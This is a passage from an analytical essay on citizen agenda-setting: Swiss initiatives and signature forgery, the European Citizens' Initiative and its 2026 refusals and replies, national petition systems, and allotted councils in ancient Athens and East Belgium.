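The same article reports on a newer version of Wagner's research, which he has since published. He still finds that initiatives make the agenda more balanced and that the elite has more influence over the laws, but he now compares Switzerland more favourably with other countries. In 2021 he described Swiss outcomes as "similarly skewed" to those of other democracies. He now finds that rich and educated people still have more influence than others but are more constrained than elsewhere. He also argues that the tendency to keep things as they are benefits all citizens, not just the wealthy. He still considers direct democracy "too weak to eliminate the affluence and education bias in representation". The newer data cover almost 50 years, but the earlier set included a few questions from as far back as 1972, so the two versions may rest on much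 the same evidence.

Direct democracy has the most to correct where politicians disagree with voters. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) examined this by comparing Swiss cantons, which are similar in many ways but differ in how easily citizens can use initiatives and referendums. They asked cantonal politicians and voters about ten policies on taxes, health care, education and families. They combined the answers with census data to estimate opinion in each canton, then measured the gap between politicians and voters.

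They conclude that initiatives and referendums correct policy most when politicians have clear signals that voters disagree with them. Where the two sides already agree, citizens can get the policy they want without a vote. This may explain why studies that only compare places with and without direct democracy find weak effects. Wagner cites a study of American states, which found that having these rights did not change the advantage of the rich, but frequent use reduced it.

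For a threat to work, politicians must also know that it exists and believe that someone could carry it out. Switzerland has opinion polls, a free press and regular votes, so its parliament can usually tell when voters disagree with it.

### Parties and paid collectors

Any group of citizens can launch an initiative, but political parties use them heavily. Even members of parliament, who can propose laws there, launch initiatives. Bühlmann, who wrote yearly reports on initiatives for Année Politique Suisse, counted 23 launches in 2011, a federal election year, compared with 14 in 2010 and 10 in 2012. He explained that many parties used initiatives to build momentum for their election campaigns.

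A party can gain publicity from an initiative it expects to lose, so party initiatives may fill the agenda without changing much law. According to Bühlmann, most of the successful initiatives up to 2012 came from citizens' committees with a specific cause. The 2026 votes look similar. In June voters rejected a plan by the right-wing Swiss People's Party to limit the population to ten million, which Gultasli's interview *Prof. Lutz* discusses. In September 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected a neutrality initiative by the group Pro Suisse and members of the same party (Le News, *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security*, 2026). In November the Centre Party lost a vote on taxes for married couples on the same day that the fireworks campaigners won theirs.

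According to the Bundeskanzlei, committees also regularly hire professional organizations for at least part of the work. These firms approach people in the street and deal with the municipalities that certify the signatures. A committee with enough money can outsource much of the work, so 100,000 signatures may partly reflect its budget rather than how many people care about its cause.

Paying for signatures also creates a reason to forge them. In September 2024 Swiss newspapers reported suspicions that commercial collectors had forged thousands of signatures for national initiatives. The Chancellery had tightened its checks at the start of that year, after more municipalities reported suspicious entries. In September it extended the stricter checks to all cantons and all initiatives and referendums. Officials now also look for patterns, such as clusters of wrong birth dates, in the entries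 that municipalities have rejected, and pass suspicious sheets to federal prosecutors.

Municipal officials certify signatures by confirming that a person with the given name, address and date of birth may vote. They have no sample signature to compare, although they may contact the person if they have doubts. The system was not designed to catch careful forgers, and one who copied correct details in varied handwriting could get past the routine check. Rejected entries are still useful evidence of forgery, because a forger who guessed at the details would produce many invalid ones.

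The official counts cannot show how widespread forgery was. The Chancellery's published number of invalid signatures leaves out those that the municipalities rejected, and no national data on those exist. The Chancellery makes no digital copies of the signature sheets and keeps them only until the government has formally confirmed the result of the vote, so investigators cannot recheck older initiatives.

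Parliament has so far left paid signature collection legal. Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate rejects ban on commercial signature collection for referendums* (2026) reports that the upper chamber rejected a ban in September 2026. A ban would remove the financial motive for forgery, but it would also favour parties and large associations, which already have members who can collect signatures. A small group with a donor but few volunteers would find it harder to collect the required 100,000 signatures.

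### What parliament can keep off the ballot

Parliament applies the admissibility test after the committee has submitted its signatures. It may declare an initiative invalid, in whole or in part, on three grounds:

- The text mixes a general request with a finished draft.
- Its parts have no factual connection with one another.
- It violates mandatory international law, such as the bans on genocide, torture, slavery and wars of aggression.

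The third ground also protects the basic rules of humanitarian law and the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency. It does not cover human rights in general, as the Venice Commission's guidelines do.

In more than 130 years, parliament has declared only four initiatives wholly invalid and one partly invalid. It invalidated one of the four, a 1950s plan to cut military spending temporarily, because nobody could have carried it out in time. It invalidated two others, in 1977 and 1995, because they combined unrelated demands, and the fourth, in 1996, because it would have sent refugees back to countries where they faced persecution.

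The partly invalid initiative came from the People's Party, which wanted to speed up the deportation of foreign criminals. One sentence in its text defined mandatory international law more narrowly than parliament did. If voters had accepted this definition, it would have restricted the test for later initiatives. Parliament struck out the sentence and let the rest go to a vote, which the party lost in 2016.

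The Swiss constitution gives parliament the unusual task of judging whether popular initiatives are valid, even though they often aim to overrule it. No court can review its decision. This follows from a wider Swiss tradition of leaving the last word on federal law to parliament and voters instead of judges. The Venice Commission would prefer that an impartial body decide, with a right of appeal.

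Parliament has rarely used this power. One reason may be that both chambers must agree to exclude an initiative. If they disagree and the chamber that considers it valid confirms its view, the initiative goes ahead. Politicians may also hesitate to tell 100,000 signers that their effort was wasted, especially when they can recommend a no vote and usually win. These incentives might change in a country where parliament lost most such votes.

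Several people and groups have proposed stricter rules for initiatives. According to reports collected by Année Politique Suisse, human rights organizations and the Club Helvétique, a group of public intellectuals, planned an initiative that would make proposals invalid if they violated fundamental rights. Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, then a member of the government, suggested printing a warning on the signature sheets of initiatives that might conflict with international law. A committee of the upper chamber preferred checking initiatives earlier to adding more grounds for declaring them invalid.

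Checking initiatives before signatures are collected would spare citizens from signing one that parliament later excludes. A warning would leave the decision to voters, though whoever wrote it could influence them. A ban on initiatives that violate fundamental rights would protect minorities better, but it would give more agenda power to whoever interpreted those rights. The present grounds for excluding initiatives leave much less to interpretation, but they let through proposals that many people consider deeply unjust.

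### The minaret ban

The best-known of these proposals came to a vote on 29 November 2009. Politicians from the People's Party and a small Christian party had collected signatures for an amendment banning the construction of minarets, the towers of mosques. Switzerland had four minarets at the time. About 5% of residents were Muslims, and most of them could not vote because they were not Swiss citizens.

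The government and parliament opposed the ban and considered it incompatible with religious freedom. They still let it go to a vote, because the right to build a minaret was not part of mandatory international law. Voters accepted the ban with 57.5% in favor and majorities in 22 of the 26 cantons. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights declined to examine two complaints because the applicants had no plans to build a minaret and so were not direct victims of the ban. The ban is still in the constitution.

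Neither a low signature threshold nor an honest count protects a minority in such a case. The initiative gave citizens a way around politicians who would not have acted, and a majority used it to restrict the religious practice of people who mostly had no vote. There was a precedent in 1893, when the first initiative that Swiss voters accepted banned the slaughter of animals without stunning, which made kosher slaughter illegal. Concern for animals and hostility to Jews both played a part in that campaign.

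Supporters of the minaret ban replied that Muslims could still worship freely and that a minaret was a symbol of political power, not a religious necessity. But this argument lets the majority decide what another religion requires. It also doesn't explain why the ban covered minarets but not church towers.

A more general defence is that a country handles a divisive issue better by voting on it than by keeping it off the agenda. Swissinfo quotes Nicolas Kolly, a member of parliament for the People's Party, who calls the right to vote on such matters "one of the best guarantors of the stability and cohesion of our country". The theatre director Milo Rau has suggested that voting can unite people even when the initiative fails. Suppressing a widely held view can breed resentment, and an open vote shows how many people hold that view. But the benefit to the country does not compensate the minority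 that loses.

Defenders can also point out that opponents could repeal the minaret ban by collecting 100,000 signatures and winning the same majorities that were needed to introduce it. So far no such initiative has come to a vote. In 2021 the campaigners behind the minaret ban won another vote, with 51.2% supporting a ban on covering the face in public.

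## The European Citizens' Initiative and petitions that can only ask

Since April 2012, the European Citizens' Initiative has let EU citizens ask the European Commission to propose an EU law. If at least a million of them support a request, the Commission must consider it and answer in public, but it does not have to propose anything. Unlike a Swiss initiative, the request never goes to a vote of citizens. In the terms used here, the European Citizens' Initiative is an agenda initiative, and the best documented one that works across national borders.

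### From seven organisers to a reply

*Regulation (EU) 2019/788 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets out the procedure. At least seven EU citizens living in seven different member states form a group of organisers and send their text to the Commission, which normally decides within two months whether to register it. Only signatures collected after registration count. The organisers choose a starting date within six months of registration and then have twelve months to collect signatures. The Commission translates the text into all the official languages and runs a free website where people can sign.

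Besides the million signatures, organisers must reach a minimum number in at least seven of the 27 countries. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total, now 720. Germany has 96 seats, so its minimum is 69,120. Malta has six, so its minimum is 4,320, a share of its population about nine times as large as Germany's. These minimums do little to spread support evenly, because organisers could meet them in the six smallest countries with about 31,000 signatures and collect the other 969,000 in Germany.

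National authorities check the signatures. The organisers then submit the initiative, meet Commission officials and speak at a public hearing in the European Parliament. The Commission has six months from the submission to state what it will do and why.

The Commission's answer matters so much because the Commission has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws. EU ministers and the European Parliament can also request a proposal, and the Commission may turn them down too. A successful initiative therefore gives citizens a formal hearing before the agenda setter, but the Commission still decides whether to propose a law.

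### The registration test

Registration is an admissibility test, and the Commission applies it before anyone can sign. Apart from formal requirements for the group of organisers, it must refuse an initiative in three situations:

- Some part of the text manifestly falls outside the Commission's powers to propose a law.
- The initiative is manifestly abusive, frivolous or vexatious.
- The initiative is manifestly contrary to the EU's values or to the rights in its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

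The values are those in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including the rights of minorities. The word "manifestly" means the Commission should register doubtful cases. It is not supposed to judge at this stage whether a proposal is a good idea.

If an initiative's only fault is that it exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission must warn the organisers within a month, and they have two months to amend it. If they don't remove the fault, the Commission can still register the parts within its powers, as long as those include the main objectives. The regulation doesn't provide for amendment or partial registration when an initiative conflicts with EU values, so one unacceptable demand can block the whole initiative, even if its other demands are ordinary.

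In the first three years, under an older regulation, the Commission refused 20 of 51 requests, nearly all because it thought it lacked the power to act. Refusals have since become rare. In September 2025 it turned down an initiative on the ethics of elected representatives. This was only the second refusal since the current rules took effect in January 2020, according to the European Commission's *Commission decides on request for registration of a new initiative* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission rejects ECI registration calling for initiatives on ethics* (2025) reports that the organisers had asked for a recommendation, whereas an initiative must ask for a legal act. The chance for organisers to amend their requests and several court defeats for the Commission probably explain part of the decline.

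### The first refusal over values

For fourteen years the Commission never refused to register an initiative on the ground that it conflicted with EU values. It registered One of Us, which sought to end EU funding for research involving human embryos, and later My Voice, My Choice, which asked for EU money to widen access to abortion. It also registered an initiative to define marriage as the union of a man and a woman. People with sharply opposed moral views could therefore all put their requests to the public.

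That changed on 22 July 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1922* (2026) refused an initiative called Save Europe Act. Its organisers wanted a temporary halt to new "non-Western immigration channels", including visas for study and family reunification. They also wanted "remigration", meaning the return of people to their countries of origin. This would apply to migrants staying illegally, rejected asylum seekers, and other non-European migrants whose stay "places a serious burden on Member States". The initiative also included more conventional measures, such as stronger border controls and mutual recognition of decisions to return people.

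The Commission reasoned that every objective in the text was based on halting immigration. The organisers had justified the halt by appealing to the "ethnic and cultural continuity" of Europe's native peoples, so it would sort people by origin instead of by criteria for managing migration. The Commission concluded that this was racial and ethnic discrimination, which the Charter forbids.

In their comments, the organisers said "non-Western" referred only to migration from outside the EU and to citizens of non-EU countries. The Commission replied that the text singled out non-EU citizens of one kind of origin. The organisers also relied on the EU's treaty duty to respect its member states' national identities. The Commission answered that this duty protects only identities compatible with the EU's values, and cited a judgment the EU's highest court had given against Hungary three months earlier.

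*Save Europe Act* (Remlinger, 2026) confirms that the Commission had never before refused an initiative on this ground, and reports that the decision is now being challenged in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The campaign said it had already gathered nearly 600,000 signatures informally, according to *Far-right activists to sue European Commission over 'remigration' rejection* (Genovese, 2026), but none of them would count toward the million.

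Eva Vlaardingerbroek, one of the organisers, objected to the power itself. *Brussels Blocks 600,000 Europeans From Demanding an Immigration Halt* (Kottász, 2026) quotes a statement in which she asked, "Who gets to decide what those European values are?" Her answer was the Commission, which is only partly right. The Commission decides first, but it has to apply a treaty it cannot change, publish its reasons and defend them before judges it does not control.

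Her objection applies more strongly to the breadth of the test. The Swiss ban on minarets passed Switzerland's narrower test but might well fail the European one, depending largely on how the Commission interpreted a word such as "equality".

Alemanno, a law professor who has long campaigned for wider use of citizens' initiatives, thinks the organisers' wording gives the Commission the stronger legal case (2026). He sees the political choice as harder, because registration would have given the campaign an official platform, translations and a system for collecting signatures, while refusal gave it an opponent and supported its claim that Brussels silences dissent.

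### What the courts will correct

The courts have repeatedly overruled the Commission on registration. In 2014 the Commission refused to register Stop TTIP, an initiative against planned trade agreements with the United States and Canada. It argued, among other things, that a decision to open negotiations is only a preparatory step and not a legal act that citizens could ask it to reverse. The General Court disagreed in 2017, finding that nothing justified excluding such a request from democratic debate, according to EU Reporter's *European court rules StopTTIP citizens initiative was a legitimate contribution* (2017). By then the EU had signed the agreement with Canada and the American talks had stalled. The organisers had also collected more than three million signatures outside the official process, but these had no legal effect.

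The courts demand much less of the Commission once an initiative has its million signatures. The organisers of One of Us gathered 1.7 million, and the Commission rejected the whole request in 2014. They sued and lost twice, the second time before the Court of Justice in 2019. Brandt (2026), in *From Petition to Policy*, concludes from these rulings that citizens have a right to be heard, to receive a reasoned answer and to challenge an arbitrary refusal to register, but no right to a proposal. Judges check whether the Commission has given adequate reasons and leave the policy to the Commission.

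The Minority SafePack initiative went through both kinds of review. Its organisers wanted the EU to do more for national and linguistic minorities, and in 2013 they submitted eleven proposals. The Commission refused to register any of them because some lay outside its powers, but it did not say which. In February 2017 the General Court annulled the refusal for lack of reasons, and the next month the Commission registered nine of the proposals. Romania sued to have that registration annulled and lost.

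The organisers then collected more than 1.1 million valid signatures and submitted them in January 2020. That December the European Parliament backed the proposals by a large majority. A month later the Commission declined to propose a law on any of the nine. It said the EU lacked the power to act on some of them, and it considered existing laws and programmes sufficient for the others. The organisers sued again, but the General Court upheld the reply in 2022 and the Court of Justice did so in 2025, so after twelve years the initiative had produced no legislation.

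### What the Commission did with successful initiatives

By Alemanno's count, the Commission had registered 135 initiatives by August 2026. Fourteen of them, about one in ten, had reached a million signatures and received a formal reply, while some of the others were still collecting. On 12 November 2026, according to the European Commission, organisers submitted an initiative to suspend the EU's association agreement with Israel, so the next reply is due by May 2027.

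How many of the fourteen led to a law depends on what counts as leading to one. EFA, a European party of regional and minority movements, complains in *A heavy blow to direct democracy* that not one led directly to a legislative act in the first 13 years. The party wrote this in September 2025, just after the Commission turned down an initiative on regional funding that the party supported. Brandt uses a looser standard and finds several laws that took up part of a request. The table shows what followed the ten successful initiatives she analysed, with later developments added.

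| Initiative | Main request | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Right2Water | Recognize a human right to water and keep water services out of market liberalization | EU rules on concessions exempted water; a 2020 law strengthened access to drinking water |
| Ban Glyphosate | Ban a widely used weedkiller | No ban; a 2019 law made food safety assessments more transparent |
| End the Cage Age | Phase out cages for farm animals | The Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023 and missed the deadline |
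| One of Us | End EU funding for research involving human embryos | No change |
| Stop Vivisection | Ban animal testing | No new law; a scientific conference in 2016 |
| Minority SafePack | Nine measures for minorities | No new law |
| Save Bees and Farmers | Cut synthetic pesticides by 80% by 2030 and end their use by 2035 | The Commission pointed to a pending pesticide law, then withdrew it in 2024 |
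| Stop Finning | Ban trade in detached shark fins | An impact assessment and new customs codes |
| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics | Plan an end to animal testing by law | A plan without legal force, published in June 2026 |
| Fur Free Europe | Ban fur farming and fur sales | Scientific and economic studies; still waiting for action in August 2026 |

Brandt sorts these outcomes into three patterns. Right2Water, Ban Glyphosate and End the Cage Age had influence because their requests fitted laws or strategies the Commission was already working on. One of Us, Stop Vivisection and Minority SafePack ran into limits on the EU's powers or into ethical and scientific disputes the Commission did not want to reopen. With the other four, the Commission welcomed the concern and started studies and consultations, which can satisfy its duty to respond while postponing any decision.

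The number of signatures explains little about an initiative's effect. One of Us was among the most widely signed initiatives and changed nothing. Brandt's categories, however, partly describe outcomes after the fact. End the Cage Age, her clearest case of influence on the agenda, could equally illustrate delay, since the promised law did not arrive on time. When citizens ask for something the Commission already wants, it is also hard to know how much difference they made. Right2Water left the clearest trace, because the text of the drinking water law mentions the initiative.

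### Abortion and video games

In two replies from 2026, the Commission offered something without proposing a law. The initiative My Voice, My Choice asked for EU funding to help countries provide abortions to women who cannot get them safely where they live. According to the European Commission's *My Voice, My Choice*, the organisers submitted 1,124,513 verified signatures in September 2025, and the European Parliament voted to support the initiative in December.

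In its reply of 26 February 2026, the Commission declined to create a new fund. It said governments could voluntarily use the European Social Fund Plus, an existing programme, to support access to abortion that is legal under their own laws. They would set their own conditions and use or reallocate money already available to them. This helps only where a government wants to use the option, and it leaves less money for the programme's other purposes.

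Opponents still considered it a serious concession. One of Us, by now a permanent federation, had earlier tried and failed to stop EU funding of embryo research with its own initiative. In a statement on the day of the reply, One of Us (2026) welcomed the decision not to create a new fund, but accused the Commission of overstepping its powers by opening an existing one to cross-border abortion for the first time. With its reply, the Commission had settled a dispute about what EU money may pay for, without a vote on any law.

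Some videogames stop working when the publisher switches off its servers, and the organisers of Stop Destroying Videogames wanted publishers to leave them playable. They did not ask publishers to keep supporting the games or to give up their intellectual property, and they explained at the hearings that they meant only future games. The European Commission's *Commission to examine European Citizens’ Initiative called ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026) reports 1,294,188 valid signatures, with national minimums met in 24 countries.

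The full reply, the European Commission's *On the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026), came on 16 June 2026, 25 months after the organisers applied for registration. The Commission had consulted the industry, consumer groups and national consumer authorities. It accepted that few publishers take steps to keep old games playable. It reported the consumer groups' argument that some single-player games go online only to confirm who the player is, and could easily work without the publisher. But it decided that a legal obligation "would not be proportionate", because it could interfere with copyright and trade secrets, raise costs and create security risks.

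The Commission offered to explore a voluntary code of conduct with the industry, to make players more aware of their existing rights, and to cover discontinued games in a report on consumer law due by the end of 2026. Players may already be entitled to a partial refund if a game is discontinued earlier than they could reasonably expect. But they had asked for games that keep working, and the consumer groups had told the Commission that most people would rather keep a game than get a refund.

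The British government received a petition with the same request and answered in 2025 that it had no plans to change the law. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) describes a California bill that would generally require publishers to keep games usable for three years after the last sale and to offer a way to continue playing after that. The California legislature took up the idea because some of its own members wanted to, and the bill passed a state senate committee in June 2026.

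### Petitions to a parliament

Some countries let citizens put a request directly to the body that makes the law. The percentages in the table are approximate.

| System | Signatures needed | Share of voters | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1,000,000 in 12 months | 0.3% | The Commission must reply |
| Finland | 50,000 in six months | 1.1% | Parliament must take up the initiative |
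| United Kingdom | 10,000 or 100,000 in six months | 0.02% or 0.2% | The government replies at 10,000; a committee considers a debate at 100,000 |
| Austria | 100,000 | 1.6% | The lower house must deal with the request |

Finland's system, which also began in 2012, has the clearest record of producing laws. Citizens may submit a finished bill, and parliament can pass it without waiting for the government. The first citizens' bill to pass legalized same-sex marriage. The governing coalition was divided on the issue, so the government proposed nothing, and in early 2013 a parliamentary committee voted nine to eight not to take up a bill from individual members. Citizens then collected about 167,000 signatures for their own bill. The committee recommended rejecting it, but this time the whole parliament voted, and it passed the bill by 105 votes to 92 in November 2014.

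There was therefore a majority for the change, and the initiative got it past the people who controlled the agenda. Opponents later used the same procedure, gathering more than 100,000 signatures to restore the old definition of marriage, but parliament rejected their proposal in 2017. Finnish initiatives have also led to a law on the legal parenthood of female couples and, in 2022, to abortion on request in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. Dozens of initiatives have reached parliament, but probably only about one in twenty has become law. Initiatives lapse if parliament has not dealt with them by the next election.

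The same route is not available in the European Union. The European Parliament supported both Minority SafePack and My Voice, My Choice, but it could not turn either into a bill because the Commission would not propose one. An agenda initiative can get past a gatekeeper when it leads to a vote by someone else, but it has far less power when the gatekeeper also decides how to respond.

British petitions usually lead to a parliamentary debate without a vote on a law. The most popular one, in 2019, asked the government to cancel the country's departure from the EU. It gained more than six million signatures and parliament debated it, but the government refused. Petitions have no meaningful success rate, because many ask for something other than a law and policies can change for other reasons. In 2015 the government told petitioners who wanted a tax on sugary drinks that it had no plans for one.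 It announced the tax five months later, but health officials and a parliamentary committee had also recommended it in the meantime.

Austria has had its petition system since the 1960s, and roughly a hundred petitions have gone through it. A few have clearly changed the law, including the first, in 1964, which led to a reform of public broadcasting. Here too, a large number of signatures does not guarantee success. In 1982 more than 1.3 million people, a quarter of the electorate, signed against a new conference centre in Vienna, and the government built it anyway. In 2018 almost 900,000 people asked for a smoking ban in restaurants. The governing parties refused, but their coalition collapsed in 2019 and parliament passed the ban within weeks. The petition had helped keep the ban on the political agenda and had shown the other parties how popular it was.

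### A suggestion box with a reply

Critics of the European initiative object that it takes a great deal of work and the Commission usually declines the request. Brandt cites the legal scholar Erik Longo, who called the follow-up "weak and unconvincing". The critics' best evidence is that organisers have to coordinate volunteers in several languages and collect a million names, and the Commission may then answer that existing law is sufficient, which it could have told them at the start. People who go through this may trust the institution less than if nobody had invited them to take part.

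Defenders reply that a million people are a tiny, organised part of a population of 450 million. Brandt, who shares much of the criticism, thinks the Commission has a duty to weigh each request against the interests of those who could not afford a campaign. The figures partly support her concern. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026) reports that Germans gave 28% of the signatures for the fourteen successful initiatives, though fewer than one in five EU residents live in Germany. In Hungary the signatures equal 16% of the population, probably because two of the initiatives appealed to Hungarian minorities abroad and their supporters at home.

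Money matters less consistently. Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics reported €2.2 million in funding and Fur Free Europe €1.9 million, whereas the organisers of a successful initiative against conversion practices (attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity) reported none. A campaign for fair pay in the clothing industry raised about €730,000 but fell short of a million signatures.

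Defenders also look for influence outside the formal replies. Alemanno argues that initiatives that formally failed have often achieved more than those that succeeded. Stop TTIP helped turn trade policy into a public issue, and a campaign for a single mobile phone tariff added to the pressure to abolish roaming charges, though it never came near a million signatures. These claims are plausible but hard to test, because the EU had been cutting roaming charges by law since 2007 and many other organisations opposed TTIP, the proposed trade agreement with the United States.

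He expects the Commission to become more responsive as initiatives multiply, because parties and movements can reuse their networks of supporters and it cannot keep ignoring them all. Registrations have risen to 16 in a little over a year, compared with a long-run average of about nine a year, but the Commission's replies have not yet changed. During this increase, it declined to propose a law for either My Voice, My Choice or Stop Destroying Videogames.

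## Agenda councils drawn by lot, from Athens to East Belgium

An agenda council lets people drawn by lot choose which topics go on the agenda, whereas a petition leaves that choice to the authority that receives it. Council members do not need to collect signatures or win votes. The idea is at least 2,400 years old, but few modern governments have tried it. The best documented trial is in a Belgian region of about 77,000 people.

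### The Athenian Council

The Council of 500, whose one-day chairmen presided over Athenian politics, also prepared the business of the assembly. Any citizen could speak and vote there, which excluded women, slaves and foreigners. Each year the Athenians drew by lot fifty councillors aged thirty or over from each of the city's ten tribes. Within a tribe, every village or neighbourhood had seats in proportion to its population. Nobody could serve more than twice. *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith, 2018) estimates that about a third of all citizens sat on the Council at some point.

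The assembly usually debated a matter only after the Council had considered it. The Council could send over a finished draft or an open item, which named a subject and left the proposals to whoever came forward. Citizens in the assembly could reject a draft and pass something else. According to *On what the Council of 500 did and did not do* (Canevaro, 2019), the assembly could also force the Council to put a subject on the agenda of its next meeting.

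Historians can estimate what share of decrees began as Council drafts, because the wording of a decree cut in stone often shows where it came from. Canevaro estimates that roughly half of the decrees from the fourth century BC began this way, and adds that the assembly ratified these without discussion. Osborne (2016), in *The Changing Face of Athenian Government*, shows that the share fell from 60% (82 of 136 decrees) between 403 and 338 BC to 21% (11 of 53) between 337 and 323 BC. It rose above 80% after about 262 BC, when Athens had lost most of its power.

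The count puts the remaining decrees in one group, whether they grew out of open items or the assembly rejected the Council's draft or added to it. So the assembly may have contradicted the Council much less often than the figures suggest. Most of the inscriptions from 337 to 323 BC record honours for individuals, which makes them a poor guide to decisions on war or taxes.

Osborne connects the fall in Council drafts with a few dominant politicians. One of them, Stratokles, moved at least 26 decrees between 307 and 301 BC, and only one certainly began as a Council draft. Osborne presumes that Stratokles had supporters on the Council who got suitably open items onto the agenda for him. If that is right, a few friendly members and a vaguely worded item were enough for a politician to use an allotted council without controlling it.

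The Council had even less control over permanent laws, which fourth-century Athenians distinguished from decrees. It could ask the assembly whether to open lawmaking, but if the assembly agreed, anyone could propose any law. Canevaro notes that no surviving law has the formula that marks a Council draft.

Modern writers disagree about what kind of precedent this is. Bouricius describes the Council as the body that set the agenda. Owen and Smith, who admit that they are simplifying, write that the assembly set the agenda and the Council served the assembly. The inscriptions fit a position between these two, in which the Council decided when and in what form most subjects reached the assembly but could not keep out a subject that the assembly insisted on.

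### Six bodies instead of one

Bouricius thinks any single body chosen by lot faces conflicting demands. Long terms give members time to learn, but also give lobbyists time to influence them. Volunteers are more committed than conscripts, but represent the public less well. Discussion helps a group solve problems, but also lets a few confident speakers sway the rest. He therefore proposes giving each task to a different body.

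| Body | How people join | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda Council | By lot among volunteers | Choose the topics |
| Interest Panels | Anyone who volunteers, about 12 to a panel | Draft bills |
| Review Panels | By lot among volunteers, perhaps 150 to a panel | Amend and combine the drafts into a final bill |
| Policy Juries | By lot, with service nominally compulsory, at least 400 | Hear both sides and vote in secret |
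| Rules Council | By lot | Set the procedures for all the other bodies |
| Oversight Council | By lot | Supervise the staff |

The sizes are for a state or a country, and a town could manage with fewer people and fewer bodies.

Bouricius suggests choosing the Agenda Council's members through two lotteries. The first would pick people to invite, and the second would choose among those who accept so that the mix of groups matches the population. British Columbia recruited its citizens' assembly this way in 2003 and 2004.

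The members and their staff would look for neglected problems instead of waiting for lobbyists or newspapers to raise them. Bouricius's example is the poor state of American roads and water systems, which politicians have little to gain by mentioning. Anybody could also force a topic onto the agenda by petition. The Rules Council would set the number of signatures required, because the Agenda Council might ask for too many to protect its own position. The Rules Council would not know which future petitions its rule would help.

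If the same people chose the topics, wrote the bills and passed them, one member could support another's topic in exchange for a clause in a bill. Under Bouricius's design, members of the Agenda Council have less to trade because they have no say over the bill. The people who write the bill have a reason to moderate it because they know a jury will accept or reject it without further debate. Similarly, a randomly chosen proposer moderates when someone else will propose next.

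Nobody has built the whole system. It depends on most people being willing to serve if they are paid and believe that their work matters, an assumption Bouricius calls testable. He models the Policy Juries on Athenian lawmaking panels of 1,001 citizens drawn by lot, but Canevaro argues that these panels were special sessions of the assembly. Other historians are divided on this, but the case for separating the tasks does not depend on it.

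### East Belgium's Citizens' Council

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, or East Belgium, has its own parliament, which makes laws on matters such as health and education. On 25 February 2019 it unanimously passed a decree that set up a permanent Citizens' Dialogue. Niessen and Reuchamps (2022), who were among the 14 experts who designed the model, give the fullest account of the decree in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*.

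A Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses a topic and words the question. A Citizens' Assembly of 25 to 50 residents, newly drawn for each topic, then works on the question and makes recommendations. As in Bouricius's design, different bodies choose topics and draft answers, but elected politicians in parliament and the government decide what to do with the recommendations.

Council members are drawn by lot from former members of the assemblies. Under the original decree they served for 18 months, and a third of them left every six months. Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for such bodies, reports in its survey *When sortition becomes an institution* that the eight longest-serving members now leave after each assembly and eight new ones join. The chair only organizes the meetings. Nobody may hold the post for more than six months, and men and women must alternate.

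At least 16 of the 24 members must be present to choose a topic. They try to reach a consensus, and if they fail, two thirds of those present must agree. If only 16 attend, 11 members can therefore choose a topic and 6 can block one.

The first Council had no former assembly members to draw on. Each of the six party groups in parliament appointed one person, and six more were drawn by lot from a trial panel on childcare policy that had met in 2017. For the other twelve seats, the organizers invited 1,000 residents aged 16 or over and drew lots among the 115 who accepted. This acceptance rate was more than twice the average of about 5% for such panels, but almost nine in ten of those invited were still missing from that final draw. Later members also volunteered, first for an assembly and then for the Council.

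The 2019 decree let the government and each party group suggest up to three topics a year. Any two Council members or any 100 residents together could also suggest a topic. In the first round, residents sent in ideas until the end of October 2019 and then had three weeks to support up to three of them. The Council saw the results but was free to make its own choice, and it asked the first assembly how to improve conditions for patients and staff in health care.

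The council can only choose a topic that respects human rights and falls within the Community's powers, although the parliament's Bureau, on which all party groups sit, can allow a topic that goes further. The *Themenaufruf*, guidance for residents from the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft, adds that a topic should be a problem with several possible solutions, not a yes-or-no question. This suits a group that will spend several weekends in discussion. But residents who want to stop a project have to turn their demand into a broader question, and may get an answer to something they did not ask.

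### From recommendation to law

When an assembly has finished, its members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister must say what they will do about each one and give reasons for any they reject. A second public meeting is held to discuss that response, and a third, a year later, to review progress. Neither parliament nor the government has to accept the recommendations, because the Belgian constitution does not allow citizens to bind members of parliament.

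The Council has so far chosen topics for eight assemblies. The results of the first four in the table come from *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, a summary of a report on the 2019–2024 parliamentary term.

| Assembly | Topic | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Care | 7 of 14 recommendations had an effect, including grants for nursing students |
| 2 | Inclusive education | A 2022 law created an advisory board for people with disabilities |
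| 3 | Affordable housing | 20 proposals led to changes |
| 4 | Digitalization | The government's digital strategy took up several proposals |
| 5 | Integration of immigrants | Parliament debated the recommendations |
| 6 | Pupils' emotional skills | Parliament adopted its final report in March 2026 |
| 7 | Life in old age | A parliamentary committee took up the recommendations in December 2025 |
| 8 | Land use | The assembly handed over about 13 recommendations in November 2026 |

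Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form. It accepted half of the recommendations on care, the only topic for which the figures allow an acceptance rate to be calculated. *The Ostbelgien Model*, a July 2026 case study by Carnegie UK, also reports a ban on smartphones in schools. One assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025. Phones were not the official topic of any assembly, so a broad question evidently leaves members some room to raise their own issues.

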